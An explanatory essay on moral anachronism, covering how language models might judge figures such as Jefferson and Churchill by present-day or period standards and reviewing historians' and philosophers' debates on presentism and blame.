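# How language models judge historical people and practices: today's norms or the standards of the era

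## What is moral anachronism, and how could a language model commit it?

Moral anachronism means judging a past person or practice by moral norms other than those of the time, without saying so or without reason. Historians have long warned each other against it, and public arguments over statues and street names are often about it. It can also occur in the output of language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these programs about slaveholders, conquerors and inquisitors, and sometimes ask whether such people acted wrongly.

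Take Thomas Jefferson, third president of the United States and author of the line that "all men are created equal". At twenty-one he inherited 30 enslaved people from his father, according to Monticello, the museum at his former plantation in Virginia. Over his lifetime he owned 607 people, by Monticello's count, and he sold or gave away more than 100. Suppose a user asks a model whether Jefferson was wrong to own slaves. It could answer in at least three ways:

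- Yes. Owning human beings is a grave wrong, and he did it for his whole adult life.
- No. His society accepted slaveholding, and a person does no wrong by doing what his society accepts.
- Slaveholding was ordinary among Virginia planters. Quakers and other opponents condemned it on moral grounds, and Jefferson himself wrote against it.

The "yes" applies the present standard, meaning the moral norms widely accepted today in the society where the judgment is made. The "no" applies the era standard, meaning the moral norms accepted at the time and place of the act, including the disagreement that existed then. The answer about planters and Quakers is an era report, a factual statement of what people of a period thought right or wrong. It gives no verdict and endorses no view. An era report can be false, and readers can check it against letters, laws and sermons. For example, a model that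 answered that everyone in 1790 knew slavery to be evil would be factually wrong, whatever the right verdict on Jefferson is.

An ordinary phrase like "It was acceptable at the time" may report that people accepted a practice, or it may excuse the practice. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) make a related criticism of Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments. Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that calling an act wrong is already prescriptive, no matter whose opinions the model was trained on. A model that reports an era's moral views avoids this objection only as long as it says whose views they are.

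An era can also contain conflicting moral standards. Monticello's *Thomas Jefferson's Attitudes Toward Slavery* quotes Jefferson calling slavery a "moral depravity" and a "hideous blot", and describes such views as radical in a world where unfree labour was the norm. He drafted a Virginia law against importing enslaved Africans in 1778 and proposed keeping slavery out of the Northwest territories in 1784, but he profited from slavery all his life. Judging him by the standard of his era therefore depends on whose norms are used: those of his fellow planters, the Quakers, the people he enslaved, or Jefferson's own professed norms.

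*It was a Different Time*, Archer and Matheson's philosophical paper on judging historical figures by today's standards, discusses the same difficulty in the case of Winston Churchill and the Bengal famine of 1943. Churchill's views did not fit the moral standards of the Bengalis who suffered from his decisions. Acquitting him by the standards of the time therefore means counting only the standards of Britain, or perhaps of the English ruling class, and many critics hold that he fell short of even those.

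### Presentism and moral anachronism

Presentism, a broader term than moral anachronism, means reading or judging the past through present-day ideas. Historians use it both as a criticism and as a description. Armitage (2023), in *In Defense of Presentism*, counts at least five meanings among historians and considers some of them compatible with good history. A historian who studies slavery because racism is a current issue is presentist in one of Armitage's senses, even without judging anyone. In the press, the word tends to have a narrower, moral sense. Archer and Matheson quote a journalist who defends Churchill against "presentism", which the journalist defines as judging people of another time by today's standards.

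A verdict can apply today's standard without being a moral anachronism. It can name the standard, as in "By the norms most people hold today, he was wrong." It can also give a reason for applying one standard to both periods, as in "He was wrong because of what slavery did to the people he held, and that was as true in 1790 as it is now." Anyone who thinks moral truths do not change with opinion will accept that reason, but a relativist will not.

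The bare "yes" comes with no label or reason, so a reader cannot tell whether it rests on a considered view about slavery or repeats what nearly everyone now thinks. The bare "no" rests on the undefended assumption that a society's acceptance settles what is right. The philosopher Iskra Fileva has written an essay, described by the University of Colorado Boulder, on Jefferson and other long-dead figures. She thinks the standards people commonly use for such figures do not stand up to close scrutiny.

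### Wrong, though less blameworthy

A model might also answer that Jefferson was wrong to own slaves but is less to blame than someone who did the same today. These are two separate claims, not a compromise between the standards of the two periods. An act is wrong if the person should not have done it, and the person is blameworthy if others can fairly hold them at fault for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgment that someone is morally responsible for wrong or bad behaviour. Judging an act wrong therefore doesn't settle whether to blame the person who did it. *What Is an Excuse?* (2018) describes excuses as considerations of fairness that limit blame for wrongdoing, though the act remains wrong.

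Archer and Matheson give the example of an eighteenth-century teacher who hits his pupils and has no reasonable way of knowing that this is wrong. On the view they call Blame Relativism, corporal punishment may be wrong in every century, yet this teacher is not blameworthy. Someone who holds this view judges the act by the same standard in every period and considers the century only as evidence of what the teacher could have known.

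The answer about Jefferson can work the same way. A model can judge slaveholding wrong by the present standard and, under that same standard, consider his upbringing and surroundings when assessing his blame. These two judgments are consistent even if the one about blame is mistaken. Jefferson called slavery a moral depravity, so ignorance is a weak excuse for him, though theories of excuse differ on what else might count in his favour.

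An answer truly mixes the two standards when it gives conflicting verdicts on the same act, or changes standard between acts without a reason. "Slaveholding is always wrong, but Jefferson did nothing wrong, since everyone did it" plainly contradicts itself. A subtler case would be an answer that condemns Jefferson's slaveholding and then calls his plan to remove freed people from the United States moderate for its day. Monticello notes that others of his day shared this idea. Such an answer judges the slaveholding by today's standard and the removal plan by the standard of the era, without telling the reader.

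### Where a model's verdict comes from

A model's verdict on Jefferson comes from its training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict which words are likely to follow the words so far. In post-training, its developers teach it to follow instructions and then to produce the kinds of answer people prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out this sequence. Either stage could pull the verdict towards today's norms. This is an inference based mostly on what goes into training, not a measurement of verdicts.

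Pretraining text comes from many periods. Jefferson's letters are online, and a good predictor of text could in principle continue a planter's letter of 1820 in the planter's own terms. But recent writing dominates. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, examined three widely used pretraining collections, all drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The crawls date from 2013 to 2025. Their language and topics shift from year to year even within that span, so the "present" that a model learns is an average over about a decade.

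*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimates that 92% of sampled pages in C4, an older web collection, dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of older pages. The estimate is rough because it relies on the date when the Internet Archive first indexed each address, and the Archive had indexed only about 65% of the sampled addresses. It also dates the page rather than the text, so a letter written in 1820 that a library put online in 2015 counts as recent.

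Even so, old text is scarce. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a period-bounded model, which is trained only on text written before a stated year. They collected about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from 1700 to 1913, while current models train on trillions.

Later authors also wrote much of the pretraining text about earlier centuries. Monticello's web page, for example, quotes Jefferson's opinions inside a present-day account of them, so a model trained on such pages learns the opinions together with modern judgments of them. The user's question probably also pulls the model toward today's norms. It is written in today's English, in a form that present-day writers use, and the most likely continuation of such a text is a present-day answer.

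Post-training then narrows the many voices of the pretraining text to one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers first give the model example answers to imitate. In preference training, annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that all such methods depend on human labels or on models that simulate them. The annotators are people of today, not of 1790, so most would presumably prefer the bare "yes" on Jefferson to the bare "no". Luo and colleagues rejected both annotators and leading current models as sources of question-and-answer pairs, because either would bring modern perspectives into a model meant to have none.

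The example answers may matter more than the comparisons. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values, and preference training on widely used datasets mostly reinforces them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a majority opinion in the post-training data can become a larger majority in the model's answers, at least when the model answers without reasoning first. Nearly everyone now agrees about slavery, so there is little left to amplify. The effect could matter more for figures such as Churchill, on whom present opinion is divided.

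The influence of pretraining also persists through later training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models, the networks that score answers in place of annotators, inherit value biases from pretraining. Those biases can then return through the scores used in the last stage of training.

Developers also train models to follow principles written in modern documents. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, drew its 2023 list of principles partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration dates from 1948 and forbids slavery. For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans helped to pick rules for a chatbot, so the rules directly reflect present-day opinion. Anthropic's *Claude’s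 Constitution* (2026) includes equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the values for Claude to weigh, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other training consistent with the document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists forced labour among severe harms, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company trains its models towards that text. A model that has learned to treat forced labour as a grave harm in a user's request will probably judge forced labour in 1790 the same way, even though OpenAI did not write the passage to settle historical questions.

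TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a rule that the assistant should represent significant viewpoints "without imposing an editorial stance". A model that follows this rule on Jefferson may describe the standards of his era and stop there. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, a newsletter piece by rickmossart, quotes a line from Anthropic's constitution that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". That line brings the idea of moral change into the training material, though it does not specify what people believed in any given century.

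### What agreement with today's opinion leaves out

Researchers often measure a model's values by giving it survey questions and counting how often its answers match people's answers. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and compare two groups at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans. Let *n₁* be the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and *n₂* the number on which it gives the second group's. The agreement score is

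*Agr* = *n₁* / (*n₁* + *n₂*)

A score of 0.5 means that the model is equally close to both groups, and a score of 1 means that every match is with the first group. This is a sensible way to measure whose present opinions a model's answers resemble. But both counts refer to recent respondents, so the score provides no information about what people of another period thought.

Suppose one model has learned only that slavery is wrong. A second has also learned that many people in 1790 thought slavery permissible, that others objected, and that opinion later turned against it, but it gives today's answer when a question has no date. Both would give the same answers on a present-day survey. Telling them apart requires questions about a stated period and a diverging case, which is a practice for which the present standard and the era standard lead to different verdicts. A question about robbing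 a neighbour would hardly help, because people in 1790 condemned that too.

Survey answers change over time. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief universal in one age can seem absurd to a later one. They give the example of the justification of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States, and they expect future generations to see present judgments in much the same way. Delphi's makers acknowledged that its judgments centre on the English-speaking United States of the twenty-first century. If the same system had been built from the judgments of Virginia planters in 1790, it would have approved of slavery and could have matched a survey of those planters very closely.

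## What do historians disagree about when they argue over presentism?

Historians who argue over presentism are often arguing about different things. The word covers at least four practices, and a historian can do any one of them without the others. Take the medieval Inquisition, the church courts that tried people for heresy, meaning beliefs that the Church forbade. A historian might

- tell its story as a stage on the road to modern religious freedom, with the people who resisted it as forerunners of today;
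- describe a thirteenth-century heretic as a defender of human rights, a concept that heretics of the time did not use;
- choose the subject because religious persecution is in the news;
- call the inquisitors wrong because nearly everyone today rejects burning people for their beliefs.

Only the verdict on the inquisitors can be a moral anachronism. The other practices may distort the past, but they don't judge anyone.

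Armitage counts five meanings of presentism among historians, which only partly overlap with these. Four are the treatment of history as a march towards the present, the philosophical view that people can know the past only through present minds, the use of present-day categories, and the shift of teaching and research towards recent times. The fifth comes from the French classicist François Hartog, who thinks that people now live in a present that crowds out both past and future. Moral judgment is not listed separately, so someone who defends some kinds of presentism, as Armitage does, is not necessarily defending moral judgment of the dead.

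### Acton and Creighton on the Inquisition

In April 1887, Lord Acton and Mandell Creighton argued by letter about the medieval popes. Theirs is the best-known quarrel about judging the dead, and it took place almost thirty years before the first recorded use of "presentism" in English. Acton, a Catholic and a liberal, had written a critical review of the history of the papacy by Creighton, an Anglican clergyman.

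In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton first disputes Creighton's facts. Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. Acton answered that the popes from Innocent III onwards had built a system of persecution, with its own tribunal, officials and laws, and had enforced it with the death penalty. He could have understood a historian who called this severity just, but he objected that Creighton wrote as if there had been none.

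Acton thought the plea that these men lived long ago had a little value in a few cases, but could not cover men at the centre of Christendom, because Christians had known their moral code since the apostles. In a set of maxims for historians, he added that moral insight had not changed very much between past and present. He also thought high rank should count against a person. In this letter he wrote that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," and he argued that historians have to hold rulers responsible because rulers mostly escape the law.

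Creighton replied that most people had approved of the Inquisition, though he did not defend it himself. He compared it with hanging for sheep stealing, a crime the English once thought needed severe punishment. He argued that medieval people thought heresy a menace to society, and that a man who conscientiously punished it may have made an intellectual mistake without committing a moral crime. Creighton wanted to admit degrees of guilt, and he looked on past rulers with pity. But he also wrote that homicide is always homicide, and he conceded "I think he knew better" when Acton challenged him about Sixtus IV, the pope who authorised the Spanish Inquisition.

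So neither man thought that medieval approval made persecution right. They disagreed mostly about blame, and about whether a widely shared mistake excuses anyone.

Acton did not think he was judging anachronistically, because he believed that the popes and the Victorians lived under the same moral code. That defence depends on Christian ethics having changed little, and his own maxims weaken it. He tells historians to judge people and events by whether they promote the authority of conscience, but a few lines later he says that the idea of conscience is hardly older than 1700. If he was right about the date, he was judging thirteenth-century popes by an idea they did not have.

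### From Whig history to "Is History History?"

The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield shifted the argument from how historians judge the past to how they explain it. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), he attacked historians who took the side of Protestants and of Whigs, the English party that favoured a stronger parliament. He thought they start from something they value today, such as religious liberty, then look back for people who resemble its supporters and find Martin Luther. They collect the passages in Luther that sound modern, leave out their context, and trace a line from him to the present, which they mistake for a chain of causes. The method can only confirm the assumption behind it, because the historian has already decided which parts of the past to keep.

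Butterfield preferred to see the modern world as the product of the clash between Protestants and Catholics. He also thought historians of the sixteenth century should ask why people then were so prone to persecution, rather than whom to thank for religious liberty, as the Whig historian does. He thought that finding out why people did such things was already a way of "forgiving sins". Creighton's pity for past rulers is similar.

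Jack Haughton, a historian at Cambridge, argues that Butterfield believed in progress, although readers often see him as rejecting every idea of it. On Haughton's reading, Butterfield thought that progress comes out of dealings between opposed parties and that nobody can define it in advance. Armitage points out that Butterfield later wrote rather Whiggish books himself, on England and on the origins of modern science.

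In *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), the American historian David Hackett Fischer also called presentism the fallacy of *nunc pro tunc*, Latin for "now for then". His classic example was again Whig history, which focused on whatever seemed relevant to the present and neglected the rest. A historian can commit this fallacy without judging anyone morally, but writers who cite Fischer sometimes don't make that distinction. The blog post *Writing about History* (Gherkins & Tomatoes, 2022) quotes him just below a definition of presentism as interpreting the past through "modern values and concepts", which groups moral norms with all other kinds of ideas.

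Lynn Hunt returned morality to the debate in *Against Presentism* (2002), which she wrote for Perspectives on History, the magazine of the American Historical Association (AHA), while she was the association's president. She complained that students and scholars were crowding into the twentieth century, and that interpreting the past through present concerns encourages "a kind of moral complacency and self-congratulation". In her account, modern readers learn that the Greeks kept slaves, that the philosopher David Hume was a racist and that European women endorsed empire, and come away feeling superior. Hunt did not call such findings irrelevant, and she rejected full relativism. She wanted historians to hold present concerns and respect for the past in tension.

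Twenty years later another AHA president, James Sweet, returned to her warning in *Is History History?*, a column published in the same magazine, Perspectives on History, on 17 August 2022. He reported that the number of doctorates on topics after 1800 rose by 18 percent between 2003 and 2013, while the number on earlier topics fell by 4 percent. He complained that much new history ignored the values of people in their own times and served current politics.

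Sweet's examples came from both political sides. One was the 1619 Project, the New York Times's retelling of American history around slavery. Another was a tour of Elmina Castle, a former slave-trading post in Ghana. The guide left out African warfare and slaveholding and gave Sweet's mixed group a talk designed for African Americans, although fewer than one in a hundred of the captives who passed through Elmina reached North America. Sweet also accused Supreme Court justices of picking historical evidence to suit their opinions on guns and abortion.

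Many of Sweet's colleagues immediately criticised him on social media, as Clio and the Contemporary's *What AHA President James Sweet Got Wrong—And Right* (2022) recounts. The AHA temporarily suspended its Twitter account, according to *Hiding (from the Present) in the Past*, and Fox News, the Wall Street Journal and the Atlantic covered the story.

Two days after the column appeared, Sweet apologised for the harm it had done, especially for alienating Black colleagues. He wrote that he had left the impression that questions arising from grief, memory and resilience matter less than questions asked from positions of power. He said he had meant to criticise "teleological presentism", and he did not withdraw that criticism.

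*Perspectives on History* invited replies to Sweet's column. Priya Satia wrote there that the column was damaging, while Malcolm Foley, in Foley and Satia's *History as Love and The Presentist Trap*, was glad it had opened a conversation. A scholar of race in the Middle Ages wrote to the magazine to agree with Sweet about understanding people within their own world, but admitted that recent work in that field has a strong presentist bias and thought the bias was not unwarranted.

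This dispute and the defences of presentism that followed were mostly about who chooses the questions and for what purpose, although Sweet also objected to a history of "heroes and villains". The historian David Bell, in an essay excerpted on Bunk, argued that historians cannot correct for their present concerns as a scientist corrects for measurement error. Many scholars study American race relations because those relations still shape the country, and new concerns can help historians see things in the past that people at the time did not.

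Armitage also argues that refusing on principle to speak to the present does ethical harm, because historians then give up the old idea of history as a teacher of life and leave the job to people who know less about the past. Yet he wants historians to assume that past people were rational in their own terms, which he notes does not mean approving of what they did. A historian can reconstruct why people took part in a genocide without sympathising with them. These arguments do not establish which moral norms a historian should apply.

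### Does judging get in the way of understanding?

Two objections to judging people in the past remain once the other kinds of presentism are set aside. The first is that judging them takes the place of understanding them. Butterfield thought that a modern reader who dismisses the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas as a fool has stopped trying to understand him. His other example was Arius and Athanasius, fourth-century churchmen who fought over a doctrine in which the difference came down to a single diphthong. The historian's work is unfinished until it is clear why nothing seemed more urgent to them than a quarrel that a modern reader finds absurd.

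The historian Erin Bartram agrees with much of this but still judges people in the past. In *Don't We Have To Judge People By The Standards Of Their Time?* (2020), she objects to the quick conclusion that they were stupid or had no reasons. She argues that historians have to work out the reasons first, after which they may still think the choices were very bad.

Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, recommends a similar order in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)*. He wants historians to set out the facts as impartially as possible, then judge, and say by what standard. Butterfield himself wrote that assumptions do no harm as long as historians know they are making them. The objection therefore applies to hasty or hidden verdicts, but not to all verdicts. It also applies to short chatbot answers, because a single paragraph on an inquisitor has room for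 a verdict but very little room for the understanding that Bartram wants first.

The other objection, from Hunt, is that judging the past flatters people in the present. In an example from her teaching, students scorned the philosopher Hegel for his racist remarks about Africa, then noticed that their scorn depended on his own idea that people who come later see the truth better. By the same reasoning, later generations will look down on the students.

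The economist John Quiggin answers this in *Presentism and veganism* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He considers the argument that a future vegan majority will condemn today's meat-eaters, so meat-eaters should not condemn slaveholders. Quiggin, who eats meat and has heard the vegans' case, says that if they are right, he is wrong now, however many people agree with him. He defines presentism as applying the same moral judgments to past and present, and says expressly that this does not mean relying on the majority opinion of people now alive.

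That removes most of the flattery. It also means Quiggin does not judge by the present standard, because his own could condemn something most people now accept.

Quiggin also asks where the past begins. If Donald Trump's racism deserves condemnation today, it would be odd to treat the same racism in the 1960s as a neutral product of its time. Because generations overlap, the same question can be asked about earlier and earlier periods. This is a good argument against setting a date before which we shouldn't judge, but it doesn't show that 1260 was like 1960.

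Quiggin finds it hard to judge most matters before about 1600, because world views differed so much from ours. By that standard, Acton's medieval popes would mostly escape judgment. Quiggin also makes allowances for ordinary soldiers, and for people who did not support equal marriage when hardly anyone had thought about it.

### Can a historian describe without judging?

Devereaux doubts that historians who don't judge openly are neutral. He cites two earlier historians of Alexander the Great, Johann Gustav Droysen in Prussia and William Tarn in Britain. Both lived in imperial monarchies and admired the one Alexander ruled. Tarn described Alexander's conquests generously, crediting him with a vision of "the unity of mankind". Devereaux says both men left their values unstated because they assumed their readers shared them.

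Creighton's "tolerant and enlightened" has the same fault, because it presents a judgment as a description. Words that imply a judgment can be hard to avoid. Sweet mentions school boards that protested when a curriculum presented Washington, Jefferson and Madison as owners of "forced labor camps". The usual word, "plantation", makes readers think of crops before coercion.

Someone can accept all this and still decline to judge people of the past, since some words are less loaded than others and a careful writer can use fewer loaded ones. In an earlier post, *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism?* (2023), Quiggin concedes that it is hard to refute historians who say it is not their job to decide whether genocide is good or bad, though he thinks their position would hasten the decline of their discipline. One reader commented that a good account of Pol Pot's rule in Cambodia doesn't need the author's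 opinion of genocide.

The argument from hidden values shows that historians should state the values they use, but not that every history needs a verdict. Devereaux supports the second claim with a separate point about readers. People who ask a historian about Alexander usually want to know whether to admire him, and a list of what the Greeks thought doesn't answer that question. The same is probably true of many people who ask a chatbot such questions.

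### Whose standards were "the standards of their time"?

Many people settle the matter with a rule: judge people by the standards of their time. Bartram thinks that they often want the rule to stop judgment altogether. Pressed to explain it, they tend to say that someone was "a product of their time" and "didn't know any different", as if these meant the same. American founders who held slaves were certainly products of a time whose laws protected slaveholding. But many of them knew the case against slavery and rejected it. (People who really could not have known better are another matter, and Bartram would judge them more gently.)

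Devereaux is harsher about motives. In his experience, most people who insist on judging conquerors and slaveholders by the standards of their era turn out to approve of conquest or slavery. This is one blogger's experience of arguing online, and the rule could still be right even if its defenders have bad motives.

The more serious problem with the rule is that people living at the same time disagreed. Bartram writes that no society, however uniform its religion and culture, has a single standard view of anything. Enslaved people, free Black people and some white people believed that slavery was wrong, and members of all three groups acted on that belief, sometimes at great risk.

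Quiggin takes the "standards of the time" to mean the standards of the dominant class. His evidence on American slavery comes partly from its defenders and beneficiaries. John Locke, whom Quiggin calls an enslaver, used the language of anti-slavery against absolute monarchy. Quiggin thinks the slaveholders who signed the Declaration of Independence condemned themselves in their own words. The theologian Jonathan Edwards defended slavery in the eighteenth century, which he had reason to do only because others were attacking it. Slaveholders suppressed the views of enslaved people almost entirely, but the revolts are evidence of what those views were.

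Quiggin concludes from this that slavery was never "generally accepted" in modern history. His evidence shows only that slavery always had opponents, not how many there were among free people, who made the laws. That is enough to refute the excuse that nobody knew better. But it also creates a problem for Quiggin, which a reader raised in a comment on his post. If people of the time condemned slavery, a historian can condemn it by standards of the time, without presentism.

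Judging people by the standards of their own era can still produce a harsh verdict. Lucius Cornelius Sulla was a Roman general who marched on Rome, made himself dictator and had his enemies killed. Devereaux argues that Romans themselves thought badly of him. Cicero, who belonged to the same conservative side in politics, treated him as an embarrassment at best. Plutarch criticized his character severely, though he is weaker evidence for Roman opinion than Cicero because he was a Greek writing nearly two centuries after Sulla. The general picture is still clear, since Caesar, Cicero and the reforming Gracchi brothers all had defenders in the decades after their deaths, while Sulla had very few. Sulla also failed by his own standard, because he wanted to restore the Roman state in a lasting way and did not.

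Sulla's critics belonged to the elite or wrote for it, and their texts survive, while most people left none. Devereaux makes this point about Sparta, which many upper-class Greeks admired though it was a terrible place for most of the people who lived there. Anyone who reconstructs an era's views from its surviving texts learns mainly what people like those admirers thought. Creighton's statement that people generally approved of the Inquisition has the same weakness, because heretics presumably did not. He also thought that by the late fifteenth century the Inquisition had little support and the papacy had tired of it, so even the majority view depends on which decade is considered.

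An era standard is therefore a distribution of views across groups of people. A simple calculation shows how much depends on whom one counts. Suppose a society has several groups. Let *s* be a group's share of the population and *c* the fraction of that group that condemns some practice. The fraction of the whole society that condemns it is

*C* = *s₁c₁* + *s₂c₂* + …

In an invented society, 40% of people are enslaved. All of them condemn slavery, as do 10% of free people, so 46% of the whole population condemns it (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46). A historian who counts only free people will report 10%. If 20% of free people condemned slavery, the total would be 52%, a majority, even though 80% of free people did not condemn it. A language model's answer that "this was acceptable by the standards of the time" is based on one of these populations but does not specify which.

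Even a complete distribution of an era's moral views would not show which view was better. One of Quiggin's readers proposed judging people by the best standard available in their day. Another asked how to tell which standard was best, the slaveholders' or the abolitionists'. Counting the people who held each standard would only show which was more common. To decide which was better, a person living now has to use their own moral views.

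## Does living in another era make a person less blameworthy?

Someone who condemns a past practice by their own moral views still has to decide how much to blame the people who took part in it. Few philosophers who write about the past think slavery was ever right, but they disagree about whether a slave trader is less blameworthy because of the century he lived in.

Two invented English traders make the positions easier to compare. Each buys two hundred captives on the coast of West Africa, ships them across the Atlantic in chains and sells the survivors. The first sails in 1700 and the second in 1820.

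In 1700 the slave trade was legal and respectable in England, though a few Quakers in Pennsylvania had protested against slavery in 1688. Britain outlawed the trade in 1807, and by 1820 the arguments against it were widely known. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (2024) examines one group of these arguments, those based on slavery's effects on enslaved people. Ottobah Cugoano, who had survived enslavement, published his own attack on slavery in London in 1787. According to the Blog of the APA's *Racial Justice in Cugoano and Africana Philosophy* (2023), he held the British people as a whole responsible, including those who owned no slaves.

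### Three readings of "it was a different time"

Some people argue that Britain should go on celebrating Churchill because nobody should judge him by today's standards. Archer and Matheson look for the strongest form of this defence, one that fits what its supporters say, is plausible in itself, and makes clear what the two sides disagree about.

One possible answer is Temporal Moral Relativism, the view that the dominant moral standards of the time decide whether an act was wrong. On this view, the trader of 1700 did nothing wrong, provided that "dominant" means dominant among the English and leaves out the captives, but the trader of 1820 did, because English opinion had changed. The view faces the usual objection that a relativist cannot condemn an atrocity that the society of the time accepted, or praise the Quakers who protested in 1688. Even the historian Andrew Roberts, who defends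 Churchill's statue, rejects relativism because it would excuse Hitler and Stalin.

Archer and Matheson also see a problem with the main complaint of Churchill's defenders, that it is unfair to judge him by today's standards. That complaint is itself a moral judgment made today, so a relativist must say that its truth depends on today's dominant standards. If most people today think it fair to judge the dead, then for the relativist it is fair, and the defenders usually believe that they are opposing that majority.

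Blame Relativism, under which the eighteenth-century teacher is excused for hitting his pupils, avoids this problem. It holds that it is unfair to blame someone who could not reasonably have known better, whatever the majority thinks today. It also fits what Roberts says about Churchill, since he admits that Churchill was a racist and says in his defense only that almost everyone else was too.

But being free of blame is not enough to deserve a statue. Archer and Matheson also doubt that the excuse works for Churchill, because as prime minister he helped shape the opinions that are supposed to excuse him. The same doubt would apply to a rich merchant who lobbied Parliament for the slave trade in 1700.

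They find Ideals Relativism, a view about admiration, the most defensible reading. They argue that admiring someone means seeing that person as living up to an ideal, such as that of a good teacher or a heroic leader. These ideals vary by culture, so a society that values discipline has a different ideal teacher from one that values creativity. It is fitting to admire a dead person who lived up to an ideal of his own time if that ideal is close enough to a present one. Churchill could therefore be an admirable leader in the Britain of the 1940s and 1980s but not in that of the 2020s, though his part in the Bengal famine would be equally wrong in all three periods.

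They prefer this reading because it explains why people want to celebrate Churchill, not just stop blaming him. It also lets both sides weigh his achievements against his wrongs, and it makes the dispute over statues a moral disagreement rather than one about the nature of moral truth.

They prefer the best version of the defence but do not accept it. They think the leadership ideals of Churchill's day are too far from any that people should hold now. They also concede that someone would have to show that the ideals of the 1940s were different. Wide admiration at the time is not enough, because many people admired Hitler and Stalin.

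Ideals Relativism does not settle whether the slave traders were guilty. If the trader of 1700 spent his profits on schools and almshouses, as the Bristol merchant Edward Colston did, his neighbours might have seen him as a model citizen. Someone judging him today could find that ideal too remote to admire and still think him either blameless or fully to blame.

### Williams on real and notional confrontation

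The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some past societies are too remote for most kinds of moral judgment, a view he called the relativism of distance. *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (Fricker, 2010) sets out his reasoning in order to attack it. Fricker's later lecture, *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), notes that Williams first put the argument forward in 1974 and hardly changed it afterwards.

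Williams begins by distinguishing real from notional confrontations between moral outlooks. A confrontation is real when people who hold one outlook learn of another that is a real option for them. This means that a group of them could adopt it and live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves, and could afterwards make sense of having converted. If they have no way of living the other outlook, the confrontation is only notional. His examples of outlooks that can't be lived now are those of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai.

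Williams thinks words such as "good" and "wrong" apply as usual in a real confrontation but are out of place in a notional one, where people should make no judgment. The difference between the two kinds of confrontation is a matter of degree. He also holds that practically all living cultures are now in real confrontation with each other, so the restriction applies only to the past.

This differs from saying that the samurai's way of life was right for the samurai, because that is a moral judgment and Williams would make none. He pictured the philosopher Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices, and asked, "Must I think of myself as visiting in judgement all the reaches of history?"

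He made an exception for justice. He thought people can call a remote society unjust because present ideas of social justice have recognisable roots in older ones. Such a judgment is also about a whole society, so people can make it without deciding who was to blame.

Williams did not consider the Victorians too distant for us to judge morally, and the trader of 1820 lived only shortly before them. An English merchant of 1700, who kept accounts and insured his cargo, is probably close enough to judge as well. Even if he is not, the exception for justice still allows us to call the slave trade unjust.

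Fricker replies that the test does not draw the line where Williams wants it. She thinks no group of people today, unless they were cranks, could live as the Victorians did, sincerely believing that women should not vote and feeling shame at a bare ankle. If so, the test puts nearly the whole past beyond judgment, including 1820. It would also rule out judging much of the present, because Western liberals who tried to take on the outlook of a Yemeni village would be doing "Reality TV minus the TV". Williams, however, wanted people to remain free to judge living cultures.

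Fricker also sees no reason why whether people can judge an outlook should depend on whether they could convert to it. Williams's exception for justice makes his view harder to defend. If "unjust" can apply to the remote past because the idea has old roots, so can other moral words. Williams wrote that people who are horrified by human sacrifice in another culture need not have misunderstood it, since it is the deliberate killing of a captive. Fricker asks why the same reasoning should not apply to a past culture. It would certainly apply to the practice of chaining captives and selling them.

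*Can We Morally Judge the Past?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020) summarises a separate critique of Williams by George Crowder. One of Crowder's points is that religious traditions connect distant periods. This applies to the trader of 1700, who presumably read the same Bible as the Christians who later campaigned against his trade.

Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, argues that a new interpretation of what Williams meant by an "outlook" can answer Fricker's criticisms of him. Gray keeps the claim that people can judge present and recent societies, and the rule that they should stay silent where judgment is out of place.

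Fricker's example of the ankles shows how much depends on the definition of "outlook". If an outlook includes a whole way of life, hardly anyone can adopt one from another century, but if it includes less, the Victorians' outlook may be close enough to adopt. A better definition could therefore put the line where Williams wanted it, but he would still need a reason why people should not judge outlooks beyond it.

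### Fricker on blame and disappointment

Fricker suspects that Williams's real unease was about blame. In his remarks on justice and on human sacrifice, he sets blame aside as a separate question. She keeps this unease but drops the rest of his relativism. Her own view, the relativism of blame, is that people may judge acts from any century but should not blame a person whose place in history or culture made the necessary moral thought unavailable.

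Fricker gives the example of a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who regularly caned boys. He took no pleasure in it, did not deceive himself, and thought it right, as most people then did. Fricker calls the caning assault, and morally bad, but she does not blame him, because he followed the routine moral thinking of his day.

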